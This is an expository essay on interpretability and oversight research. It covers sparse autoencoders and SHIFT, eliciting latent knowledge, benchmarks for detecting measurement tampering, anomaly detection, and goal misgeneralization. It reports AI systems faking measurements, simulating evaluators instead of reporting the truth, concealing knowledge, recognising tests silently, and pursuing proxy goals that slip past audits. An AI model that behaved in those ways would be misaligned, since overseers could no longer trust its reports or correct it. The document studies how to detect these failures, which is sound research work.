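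An investigator with access to the activations can tell the models apart by creating combinations of features that the data lack. Suppose both of the heating firm's models compute a₁, which is 1 for a correct diagnosis, and a₂, which is 1 for a Northgate graduate. One model's score is a₁ and the other's is a₂, and the two scores are equal for every past applicant. If the investigator sets a₂ to zero for a Northgate graduate who diagnosed the boiler correctly, the model that uses the diagnosis still gives a score of 1, while the model that uses the college gives 0. This test needs no new applicants or labels, but the investigator has to know that a₂ represents Northgate.

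### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real network, it can be hard to say what a single activation represents. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a unit in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Using a concept direction avoids this problem, but only for concepts somebody has already thought of.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, without anyone naming the concepts beforehand. It rewrites each set of activations as a combination of a few entries. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write this as

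x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model, and each vᵢ is a direction of length 1, called a feature. The number fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is active, b is a constant, and the error ε(x) is the part of x that the dictionary does not reproduce.

Unlike the autoencoder in AEquity, which compresses each record, this one has far more features than there are activations. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many, or 32,768 features for 512 activations. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimise

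‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

where x̂ is the reconstruction and no fᵢ can be negative. The left-hand term penalises errors and the right-hand term penalises using a lot of features, with λ setting the balance.

Suppose a model has two activations and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) equal 1.2 times (1, 0) plus 1.6 times (0, 1), which gives a penalty of 2.8λ. They also equal 2 times (0.6, 0.8), which gives a penalty of 2λ, so training favours the description with a single feature. Researchers hope that features learned this way correspond to single concepts, since any one sentence involves only a few of the many concepts a model represents.

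A researcher names a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and looking for what they share. Crowdworkers rated the features that Marks and colleagues found as significantly more interpretable than the model's individual neurons.

### Professors and nurses

Marks and colleagues used SAEs in a method called SHIFT, which tries to find and remove a shortcut using only ambiguous data. They tested it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell the two professions apart.

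They then tested the classifier on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It matched the person's profession 62% of the time and the person's gender 87% of the time. SHIFT uses none of this balanced data. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the ambiguous biographies, and keep those with the largest effects.
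2. Have a person inspect each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model runs.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same ambiguous biographies with those features still switched off.

The effect of a feature a is

m(x with a set to 0) − m(x)

where m is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. If removing a feature lowers that probability from 0.99 to 0.60, its effect is about 0.5. Removing every feature in turn would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, averaged over ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

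This is safer than choosing features just because they are active when the model gives a particular answer. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prompted the language model Gemma-2-9B with "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that ranked highest on a measure of association barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and sparse autoencoders, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases where it had any effect. Linear probes did so in only 17% to 35%.

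SHIFT's first step left 67 features, of which Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant. Most of these related to gender, such as features that were active on female pronouns or promoted language associated with women. The table shows percent accuracy on the balanced set. The column for male nurses and female professors can be calculated from the two before it, because a classifier that gets the profession of these people right must get their gender wrong.

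| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Male nurses and female professors | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.5 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 84.5 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 91.1 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 84.2 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 52.3 | 41.5 |
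| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 93.6 | 91.9 |

A perfect profession classifier would match gender 50% of the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the reliance on gender. With retraining, SHIFT did about as well overall as a classifier trained on balanced data. This is particularly encouraging because gender still perfectly predicted the training labels. If much information about gender had remained in an easily used form, retraining could have restored the classifier's reliance on it.

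Removing neurons worked much less well. Marks and colleagues found that essentially none of the influential neurons were interpretable, so they gave up on having a person choose which to remove. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose, the classifier was right on only about half of the male nurses and female professors.

The experiment differs slightly from Marks's formal problem, which is to tell a good classifier from a bad one, because it had only a bad one. Marks thinks the task is harder without a good classifier for comparison. But an auditor who finds gender features in a single model still needs to know how many a good model would have. Applying the same inspection to the classifier trained on balanced data would help answer this.

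### Did the wider text give the answer away?

Marks and colleagues named the features by reading passages from The Pile, a large, general text dataset that they had also used to train the SAEs. The Pile presumably includes many passages about male nurses and female professors. If those passages allowed them to recognise a gender feature, they solved something closer to the relaxed version of the problem.

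They used no extra labels or biographies from the task. Marks also expects that the features would have been about as easy to name from the ambiguous biographies alone. A reader can see that a feature is active on the word "she" even when every "she" refers to a nurse. The reader couldn't strictly rule out that the feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to nurses, but that would be an odd thing for a model to learn. Marks concedes that such alternatives could be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviour.

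This reply is plausible for naming the features, and someone could test it by hiding The Pile from the people who name them. It is less convincing for training the SAE. In the ambiguous biographies, gender and profession always go together, so an SAE trained only on these might have merged parts of the two into the same features. Removing those features would also have removed some of the evidence about profession, much as He and colleagues found when they erased an attribute correlated with the task. The general text probably helped because gender and profession appear separately in it.

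The rules of the hard version allow that, but it limits where the method will work. General text contains many examples of men, women, nurses and professors in different combinations, but the heating firm would have trouble finding text in which Northgate College and skill with boilers vary independently.

### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE doesn't reproduce activations exactly. In Pythia-70M, the error accounted for 1% to 15% of the activations' variance, and it could contain a shortcut. Marks and colleagues include the error when they estimate effects, so they can tell whether it matters to the classifier, but they can't interpret it. On a separate grammar task, removing the errors from the model's residual stream severely disrupted its performance.

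Rare concepts are particularly hard for SAEs to capture. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) describes an earlier SAE that had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops. Its developers estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion words or word fragments might take a billion features, and a single technical college could easily be that rare.

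Muhamed and colleagues therefore trained specialised SAEs. For the biographies, they started from a general SAE, used five biographies to find similar passages in The Pile, and trained it further on about 8 million words and word fragments from those passages. They also tried cutting the general SAE to an eighth of its size, to imitate a dictionary with important entries missing. They then repeated SHIFT with each version:

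| SAE | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Worst group after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 89.0 |
| Specialised | 90.2 | 53.4 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| General, cut down | 80.5 | 68.2 | 48.6 | 57.1 |
| Cut down, then specialised | 89.6 | 52.2 | 78.8 | 88.5 |

This result supports SHIFT less strongly than it appears to. Muhamed and colleagues ranked the features by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, rather than asking a person to judge them, and chose how many to remove by checking profession accuracy on held-out data. An investigator facing the hard version could make neither measurement. Their figures for the general SAE are also identical to those Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement, so the 12.5-point gain for the worst group may come partly from a better-informed choice of features.

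When the cut-down SAE lacked the right features, the classifier continued to rely on gender, and retraining hardly helped. Specialising the SAE fixed most of the problem. But in real use, the investigator would have no balanced data to show that features were missing, and would have to guess which specialised text to collect.

A dictionary can also contain entries that look meaningful but aren't. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that SAEs, like several other methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis, which didn't correct for multiple comparisons, found areas of its brain that seemed to predict social emotions. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each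 explanation against specific alternatives.

SHIFT does better here than an explanation nobody acts on, because removing the features changed the classifier's answers as their names implied. Marks and colleagues could confirm this only because they had held back a balanced set. An investigator without one could remove 55 of the 67 features at random and check whether this affected the classifier's answers differently from removing the features chosen by name.

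### Who decides what is relevant?

SHIFT needs a person to decide which features belong to the task. On the biographies, removing the 55 features that people had judged irrelevant gave the same overall accuracy as using balanced labels to find and remove the 55 with the largest effect on gender accuracy, and it gave higher accuracy on the worst group.

But those people were the researchers, who had built the dataset around gender. Marks and colleagues say that the method doesn't require knowing the unwanted signal in advance, and none of its steps do. Still, most people would suspect that a classifier separating nurses from professors uses gender, and could confirm it by swapping the pronouns in a few biographies. A harder test would use a shortcut as unexpected as the blurred backgrounds that Adebayo and colleagues planted, and give the features to someone who had not seen the data.

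The work also grows with the model. Somebody can read the passages for 67 features in an afternoon, but a larger model might have thousands of influential features. Researchers now often have a language model describe each feature, then test how well the description predicts whether the feature is active on new passages. Even when a description passes this test, someone still has to judge whether the feature is relevant. If the heating firm found a feature for "attended a technical college", it would have to decide whether technicians from such colleges are better at the job.

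### Truth and what clever people believe

Marks does not expect SHIFT in its current form to distinguish a model that reports the truth from one that reports what smart humans believe. An investigator could probably train the SAEs and find the influential features, but Marks expects attempts to name them to fail completely.

Investigators name a feature by looking at the passages on which it is active. A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart humans" would be active on the same statements, at least among those that anyone could check. Where the two differed, the investigator would agree with the humans and might conclude that the "true" feature was faulty. An investigator who looked at features to avoid comparing the models' behaviour would therefore end up comparing the features' behaviour, which is just as hard.

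The biographies were easier because "she" and "nurse" are different words, so a reader can see which one activates a feature. The heating firm's Northgate problem is similar, since the college and the diagnosis appear in different parts of the form. But reading the passages would not help the firm tell whether its model predicts who will be a good technician (the target) or whom the supervisor will praise (the label).

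How a model uses its features might still help tell apart two models that behave identically. A feature that represents how clever the questioner is would be suspicious if the model used it to decide what answer to give, rather than how to phrase it. Marks suggests trying to understand a feature by which other features activate it and which ones it affects. For example, a feature that represents human belief might depend on features about people, while one that represents truth might not. Nobody has shown that this works for such a pair of models.

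Marks also suggests choosing problems in which the behaviour is hard to judge but the suspicious features would be easy to recognise. For example, if a model should report what is in a vault, one could check whether any of its active features represent the vault's cameras.

### Finding concepts and acting on them

Enthusiasm for SAEs fell in 2025 after they did badly against simpler methods. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes two large evaluations. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly, even when data were scarce or labels were noisy. Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts, and four simpler methods beat the SAE at detecting them. Prompting and extra training were also better than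 the SAE at making a model mention a chosen concept. In response, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would make SAEs a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues argue that these evaluations tested the wrong use of SAEs. In each task, the researchers named a concept and then used the SAE to detect or promote it. An SAE has no advantage at detecting a named concept, because its reconstruction contains no more information than the original activations. It is more useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified. Movva and colleagues (2025), for example, used SAEs to find what predicts how many people engage with a news headline. Their method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives, including asking a language model, and people rated them as more helpful.

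Looking for an unsuspected shortcut is a task of this kind. Peng and colleagues think SAEs could help find out which features language models use in high-stakes decisions such as hiring. SHIFT uses the SAE to discover concepts and then acts on them, but an auditor could separate these steps. If the SAE pointed to gender, the auditor could use counterfactual pairs to confirm that the model relies on it, and another method to remove that reliance.

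This would also deal with unreliable features because, as Peng and colleagues note, a researcher who has put a concept into words can check it without using the SAE again. If an SAE wrongly suggests that a hiring model relies on rowing, an auditor can find out by editing some applications. The check can't find concepts missing from the SAE's dictionary, though, and for an auditor an overlooked shortcut is usually worse than a false lead.

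Peng and colleagues acknowledge two objections. Some researchers think the most important problems involve concepts people can already name, in which case SAEs deserve less attention. Others think the distinction is too sharp, since newer work has had some success using SAEs on known concepts too. The evidence on shortcuts is still limited. The main study shows that SAEs can find concepts that predict an outcome in a collection of texts, which is easier than finding what a particular model relies on. SHIFT did find what a model relied on, but in a small model with a shortcut the researchers had set up.

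### Reading activations in 2026

The two best-known industrial teams in this field have since moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team said it would work directly on problems that matter for making AI go well and measure its progress with experiments. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break networks into interpretable components and describe how these interact. The team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

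Marks's problem is more pressing because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which is one of the reasons Lindsey gives. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When models write down less of their reasoning, two models that act for different reasons are more likely to look the same from outside.

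Anthropic is still developing SAEs, with preliminary work on a new variant in its June 2026 *Circuits Updates*. But researchers now have other ways to look for concepts nobody has named. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the SAE's dictionary with ordinary text. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The two train together, and better reconstructions earn a higher reward.

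During checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with other methods. They also gave the tool to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than those with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

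An investigator comparing two behaviourally identical models could read such descriptions without having to name thousands of features. But training rewards descriptions for allowing a good reconstruction, not explicitly for being accurate. A description is also at most evidence that a model encodes a feature, so the investigator would still have to change the activations to test whether the model relies on it. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

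Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers gave up on interpreting neurons too early. One image network had made neurons look too tangled to interpret, and Cammarata blames this on the design of its later layers and weak tools for studying them. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata thinks researchers can now understand most neurons even in very large models.

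If so, an investigator could run SHIFT on a model's own neurons, without an SAE or its errors. That would contradict what Marks and colleagues found in Pythia-70M, but Pythia-70M is a small language model and they used 2024 tools. Repeating the biography experiment on a newer model would be a fair test. Even if the neurons were perfectly readable, the investigator would still have to decide whether one of them stood for "true" or for "what smart humans believe".

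## Detecting tampered measurements

Suppose an AI runs the security system of a vault that holds a diamond. A model predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan, and people choose a plan whose predicted pictures show the diamond in place. But some plans let a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. To predict the pictures accurately, the model may have to infer that the diamond is gone. Its activations would then encode whether the diamond is still there, which is what people want to know, even though training rewards only accurate predictions of the pictures.

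Researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the task of getting such a model to report on the diamond, where "latent" means hidden from whoever is asking. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the problem in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The report describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

Here the target Y\* is whether the diamond is in the vault, and the label Y is whether it appears on camera. Nobody deliberately hid the label's error in the health-cost study, but here the label differs from the target exactly when something has fooled the people who check. A more capable AI could also find more ways to fool them, so the label may become less accurate as the AI improves.

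### Reporting the diamond or the cameras

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) revisits two kinds of model from the original report. A direct translator reports what it internally represents, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. Suppose people label 1,000 plans by watching the cameras and get 50 wrong. A perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and a perfect direct translator matches only 950, so training favours the simulator. If people label only plans they can judge correctly, both models match every label, like the two models in Marks's problem.

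Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They call an answer y honest if no other answer ŷ is more probable given the model's own beliefs:

Pr(Y\* = y | what the model observes) ≥ Pr(Y\* = ŷ | what the model observes)

If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally will provably simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, a training method that does not favor one equally capable model over another may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

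The second theorem establishes only what may happen and gives no probability. It covers only methods that judge behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model. But the proofs assume that people and the model divide the world into the same variables, so they don't address the translation problem that ARC considers central.

### One vault, three programs

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, studied a narrower problem that they hoped would be easier. Measurement tampering means making several measurements of an outcome look good without achieving the outcome. They turned the vault into short Python programs. Each program starts with a list containing a diamond, and then a "protector" and a "robber" run code that can change the list. Three measurements then check whether the shiniest item has a shine of 5, whether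 the hardest item has a hardness of 5, and whether printing the vault displays the word "Diamond". The ground truth is whether the list still contains the diamond.

The first two programs below follow examples by Roger and colleagues, and the last is a simplified version of the second.

| | Diamond protected | Successful tampering | Failed tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protector | Adds shiny glass to the end of the list | Fixes the shine reading at 5, puts a hard rock at the front, and makes the vault always print "Diamond" | Only puts the hard rock at the front |
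| Robber takes the last item | Glass | Diamond | Diamond |
| Shine | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Hardness | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Printed text | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Diamond still there | Yes | No | No |

Roger and colleagues call the first program a real positive and the second a fake positive. No one could tell them apart from the measurements alone.

The data consist of a trusted set, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted set, where they may not. The detection methods never receive the truth for the untrusted set. This split could arise in practice if developers first train an AI to imitate people, whose actions they understand, and then train it with rewards until its actions become hard to follow.

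Each version of the vault data has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. The untrusted programs consist of 8,000 real positives, 2,000 fake positives, 7,000 that fail every measurement, and 3,000 with mixed results. The trusted programs are ambiguous data, while the fake positives are disambiguating data with the wrong label. The mixed results give an investigator an extra clue, which makes the problem slightly easier than the relaxed version of Marks's problem.

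Roger and colleagues built three other datasets:

| Dataset | Measurements | Truth | Training examples | Trusted | Fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault | Shine, hardness and printed text | The diamond is in the list | 25,000 in each of 8 versions | 20% | 8% |
| Generated stories about an AI told to make a profit | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phone and in the transaction records | The account holds the money | 3,825 | 11% | 13% |
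| Text properties: a passage and conditional rules for rewriting it | The rewritten text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | The last rule's condition applied | 5,313 | 25% | 2% |
| Function correctness: a program and its tests | Each test passes | The program is correct | 113,560 | 10% | 4.5% |

In the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the "truth", so the truth there is really another label.

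### How the methods work

For each dataset, Roger and colleagues started with the smallest language model that could predict the measurements reasonably well, which ranged from 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They judged each method by its AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones. A perfect predictor of "all measurements pass" would match the truth in about 92% of the vault training examples, but its AUROC for this ranking would be 0.5 because it would give real and fake positives the same score.

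The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on the trusted data alone. This works if the diamond is easier for the model to learn about than the measurements. Another baseline trains the model to predict the measurements on all the data, in the hope that it will be less confident when someone has tampered with them. Most of the other methods add a linear probe to this measurement predictor.

On the vault data, *probing for evidence of tampering* trains a probe to separate the 3,000 programs with inconsistent measurements from the 5,000 trusted ones. Roger and colleagues then apply the probe to programs that pass every measurement. The probe isn't trained on successful tampering, so the method depends on failed and successful tampering producing similar activations. For example, if an AI sometimes hacks only one of two cameras, a probe trained on those failures could detect when it hacks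 both.

*Dirtiness probing* flags unfamiliar programs, using a probe trained to separate the 2,500 trusted programs that pass everything from the 10,000 untrusted programs that also pass everything. A perfect probe would be useless because it would flag all 8,000 real positives among the untrusted programs along with the fakes. The method works only if the probe is imperfect and scores the fakes as more likely to be untrusted than the real positives.

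*Probing after concept erasure* first removes information about whether all the measurements pass. It averages the activations of untrusted examples that pass every measurement and subtracts the average for the other untrusted examples to get a direction. It then sets every example's projection onto that direction to zero and trains a probe on the trusted set. This is meant to keep the probe from using the measurements, so that it uses whether the diamond is present instead.

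Erasure can also remove information about whether the diamond is present. Suppose a model has one activation for "all measurements pass" and another for "diamond present". Trusted positives are then at (1, 1) and trusted negatives at (0, 0), a distance of 1.41. If 80% of the untrusted examples that pass are real, their average is (1, 0.8), and removing that direction leaves the trusted groups only 0.16 apart. If 20% are real, the groups stay 0.78 apart. This may be why Roger and colleagues found that erasure beat the other probes on the vault data only when fakes were common relative to real positives.

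*Exclusion fine-tuning* retrains the whole model. The model still learns to predict each measurement from all the data, but it learns to predict "all measurements pass" without the untrusted examples where they all passed. From those examples, it might otherwise learn to associate signs of tampering with a positive answer. Roger and colleagues doubt that this explains the method's success on the vault. When they left out those examples but dropped the rest of the procedure, the AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.89 for the full method.

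### How close they came to the ceiling

Roger and colleagues also trained probes on the truth itself, which gives a ceiling for what the detection methods might achieve.

| Dataset | Methods that beat the simple baselines | Distance from the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Vault | Four methods | The paper's accounts differ |
| Generated stories | Evidence of tampering (best), dirtiness and erasure | The paper's accounts differ |
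| Text properties | Evidence of tampering and dirtiness | Clearly below it |
| Function correctness | None | Far below it |

According to the paper's results section, no method comes close to the ceiling on the vault data, but its summary table lists four that do. On the stories, every method is well below a nearly perfect ceiling in both the results section and the table, but according to the discussion, the best methods on both datasets almost match the ceiling. In one analysis of the vault data, the AUROC was 0.93 for evidence of tampering and 0.91 for dirtiness. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, a score of 0.93 is at least 86% of the way from guessing (0.5) to the ceiling.

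A user also has to choose a score below which to reject examples. Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of vault programs that passed every check, assuming that the lower-scoring curve represented the fakes. They aimed to let 5% of the fakes through, and the two probes actually let through 3.8% and 3.5%. On these data, they could therefore set a sensible threshold without knowing which programs were fakes.

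The two harder datasets contain no failed tampering attempts that leave clear evidence. A program can pass some tests and fail others because of an innocent mistake, so inconsistent results are weak evidence of tampering. The models were also worse at predicting these measurements, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.84, compared with 0.91 to 0.97 on the vault and stories datasets. A model that can't predict the test results may not have computed whether the program is correct.

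The best method, probing for evidence of tampering, failed on another version of the stories. In this version, Roger and colleagues added a note to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would be inconsistent and whether there would be evidence of tampering. The probe could then learn a shortcut, detecting "the auditor will notice" instead of "someone has tampered". These differ when tampering succeeds. Training a whole model on the same task, instead of a probe on the measurement predictor, worked much better, with some variants reaching 0.90 to 0.95.

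### Would this work on a real AI?

Roger and colleagues added the tampering themselves, and no AI was trying to avoid detection. If developers penalised an AI whenever its measurements disagreed, it might learn to tamper only when it could falsify every measurement. That would remove the failed attempts that the best method depends on. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering to replace these attempts, since falsifying one measurement is easier than falsifying all of them.

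It is also unclear how well the small models tracked the diamond. Roger and colleagues replaced Python keywords and other common words in the programs with random letters. The model predicted the measurements almost as well (AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.94), and the detection results were similar. They take this as a hint that the models relied mostly on patterns unrelated to what they had previously learned about code. A model could still learn to track the diamond through disguised code, but it could also learn which snippets tend to go with passing measurements.

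The vault test was easier than real use would be in at least one respect. It left out programs in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have passed even if the diamond were missing. These programs made up half of the generated data, and a tampering detector and a diamond detector could disagree about them. Roger and colleagues left them out because either kind of detector could discourage an AI from tampering. They also used the truth to choose which methods to feature in the main paper, which may make the methods look somewhat better than they are.

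All the methods except the simple measurement predictor require a trusted set, and collecting one may be difficult. A power company could check its electricity output with several independent meters and be fairly sure that early readings had not been tampered with. Roger and colleagues contrast this with research on AI alignment, where people might recognise good work only once someone has a full solution. The heating firm is in between. It could test technicians on boilers with known faults, but it would need to know that the tests reflected how well the technicians do their job.

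These methods might be unnecessary for larger models on such simple data. Roger and colleagues expect that just asking a model trained to follow instructions would solve at least some of their datasets. They doubt this would work when a model can extract more from the evidence than people can, because human writing contains many examples of what people believe but no answers that require superhuman understanding.

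### Follow-up work since 2023

The best method scored higher on two of the original datasets when Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reran it in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Its AUROC was 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories; they give the 2023 figures as 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect that the difference comes from random starting points and the order of the data, and warn against comparing the figures directly. They did not test the two harder datasets.

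Their own method, ACE, resembles DivDis, which trains several outputs to fit the labels and differ elsewhere. For tampering, ACE trains two outputs that must both be right on the trusted set. For each untrusted example, it calculates

(1 − p₁)p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of "yes" from the two outputs. It takes the tenth of the examples with the highest values and trains the first output towards "no" and the second towards "yes". If tampering only ever makes a bad outcome look good, the first output should learn about the diamond and the second about the measurements. Nobody has to label an example to choose between them.

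ACE came within 0.01 of the best method on the vault and clearly beat the simple baselines on the stories, although it never used the untrusted measurements. It could therefore help with an AI that leaves no failed attempts behind. But Daniels and colleagues set ACE's assumed minimum rate of disagreement on the untrusted examples to 10%, and about 10% of those examples were fake positives. A real auditor would have to estimate that share. Daniels and colleagues propose a way to do so, but describe its threshold as somewhat ad hoc.

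Other researchers have tried to detect tampering without any examples of failed attempts. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests using cases without tampering to find the normal reason why a model predicts that the diamond will look safe, then checking whether that reason still applies to a new case. Experiments have instead used a cruder test of whether the model's activations look unusual.

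EleutherAI, a research group, trained models to answer questions accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and by an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". A simple anomaly detector distinguished the two cases with an average AUROC of 0.95. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) suspected that detectors were relying partly on the name, so they used 16 names for each behavior, with different names in the trusted and test sets. They also made the trusted questions easy and the test questions hard.

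One of their main detectors measures the Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

where x is a new set of activations, μ is the trusted average, and Σ records how the trusted activations vary together. With a single activation, D is just the number of standard deviations from the average. Adding names made this detector worse on most tasks, often by a large margin.

Johnston and colleagues did better with detectors that could also learn from unlabelled test data. The best had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, and none worked well for every model and task. On Llama, the detector was slightly better when the two rules agreed (0.806) than when they disagreed (0.766), so it was not specifically detecting wrong answers. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when the stakes are low but need to improve before anyone relies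 on them when the stakes are higher.

A model can also use knowledge that it denies having. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this. One model wrote replies suited to a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. Auditors revealed the secrets most effectively by writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model finish it. The researchers had planted each secret, so they could tell when an auditor had found it. But in the vault example, an auditor who got two different answers would still have to work out which one was about the diamond.

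*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to get better answers by telling the model how good the oversight is for each training example, then asking it in deployment to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This might encourage the model to use knowledge that its usual evaluators lack. But where even the best evaluator in training was fooled, the labels can't show what an ideal evaluator would have said.

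## From a proxy feature to a proxy objective

In the vault example, a model predicted what the cameras would show and people chose the plan. Many systems now also choose the plan, one step at a time. Each step changes what the system faces next, so a proxy that affects one score can also affect the steps that follow.

Suppose the heating firm hands its recruitment to an AI agent that writes the job advert, decides where to post it and picks applicants to interview. If the agent relies on Northgate College as a proxy feature, it rates an application higher when the form mentions the college, and an auditor can discover this by editing the form. But if hiring Northgate graduates is the agent's proxy objective, it might post the advert only on the college's noticeboard. Every applicant would then come from Northgate, and the agent could choose among them only by their boiler diagnoses. An auditor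 who checked only the interview decisions would find them fair.

A proxy feature affects a single decision, so changing the feature changes that decision. A proxy objective is an unintended goal that the system pursues across many choices, including choices that create the situations it will later judge. Because this goal matched the intended one in training, training put little pressure on the system to drop it.

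*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* writes a goal as a reward function R(s, a, s′), which gives a number to each step from a situation s, through an action a, to the next situation s′. The agent's expected total is

V = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

where γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less. Posting the advert earns nothing at the time, but it raises the total by changing who applies. A screening model that scores a fixed pile of applications has no such opportunity.

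### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example of a proxy objective comes from the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. The levels varied, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

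The agent's success rate can hide a proxy objective, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better just because it was better at staying alive.

More varied training largely fixes the problem in this game. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. Other games need more variety. In two of the three maze games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, agents trained the standard way kept learning the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right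 one.

One of that paper's theorems helps explain why rare exceptions may not be enough. Suppose that the best possible score in each level is 1 and that training stops once the agent's average score is within 0.01 of the best. If only 1% of levels distinguish the goals, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may accept it. The paper's remedy is to keep training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. This worked at some shares of distinguishing levels where standard training failed, though not in every case. It also requires a reliable reward in those levels, which the heating firm, unlike a game designer, can't supply.

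### Does the agent pursue anything?

A sceptic could describe the CoinRun agent without mentioning goals. It moves right and jumps when something is in the way, and it does this in every level because the levels look much the same. On this view, saying that the agent "pursues the end of the level" means only that it follows a shortcut repeatedly.

Langosco and colleagues found some support for the sceptic, because the two parts of their system behaved as if they had different objectives. The actor chose the moves, and the critic estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there.

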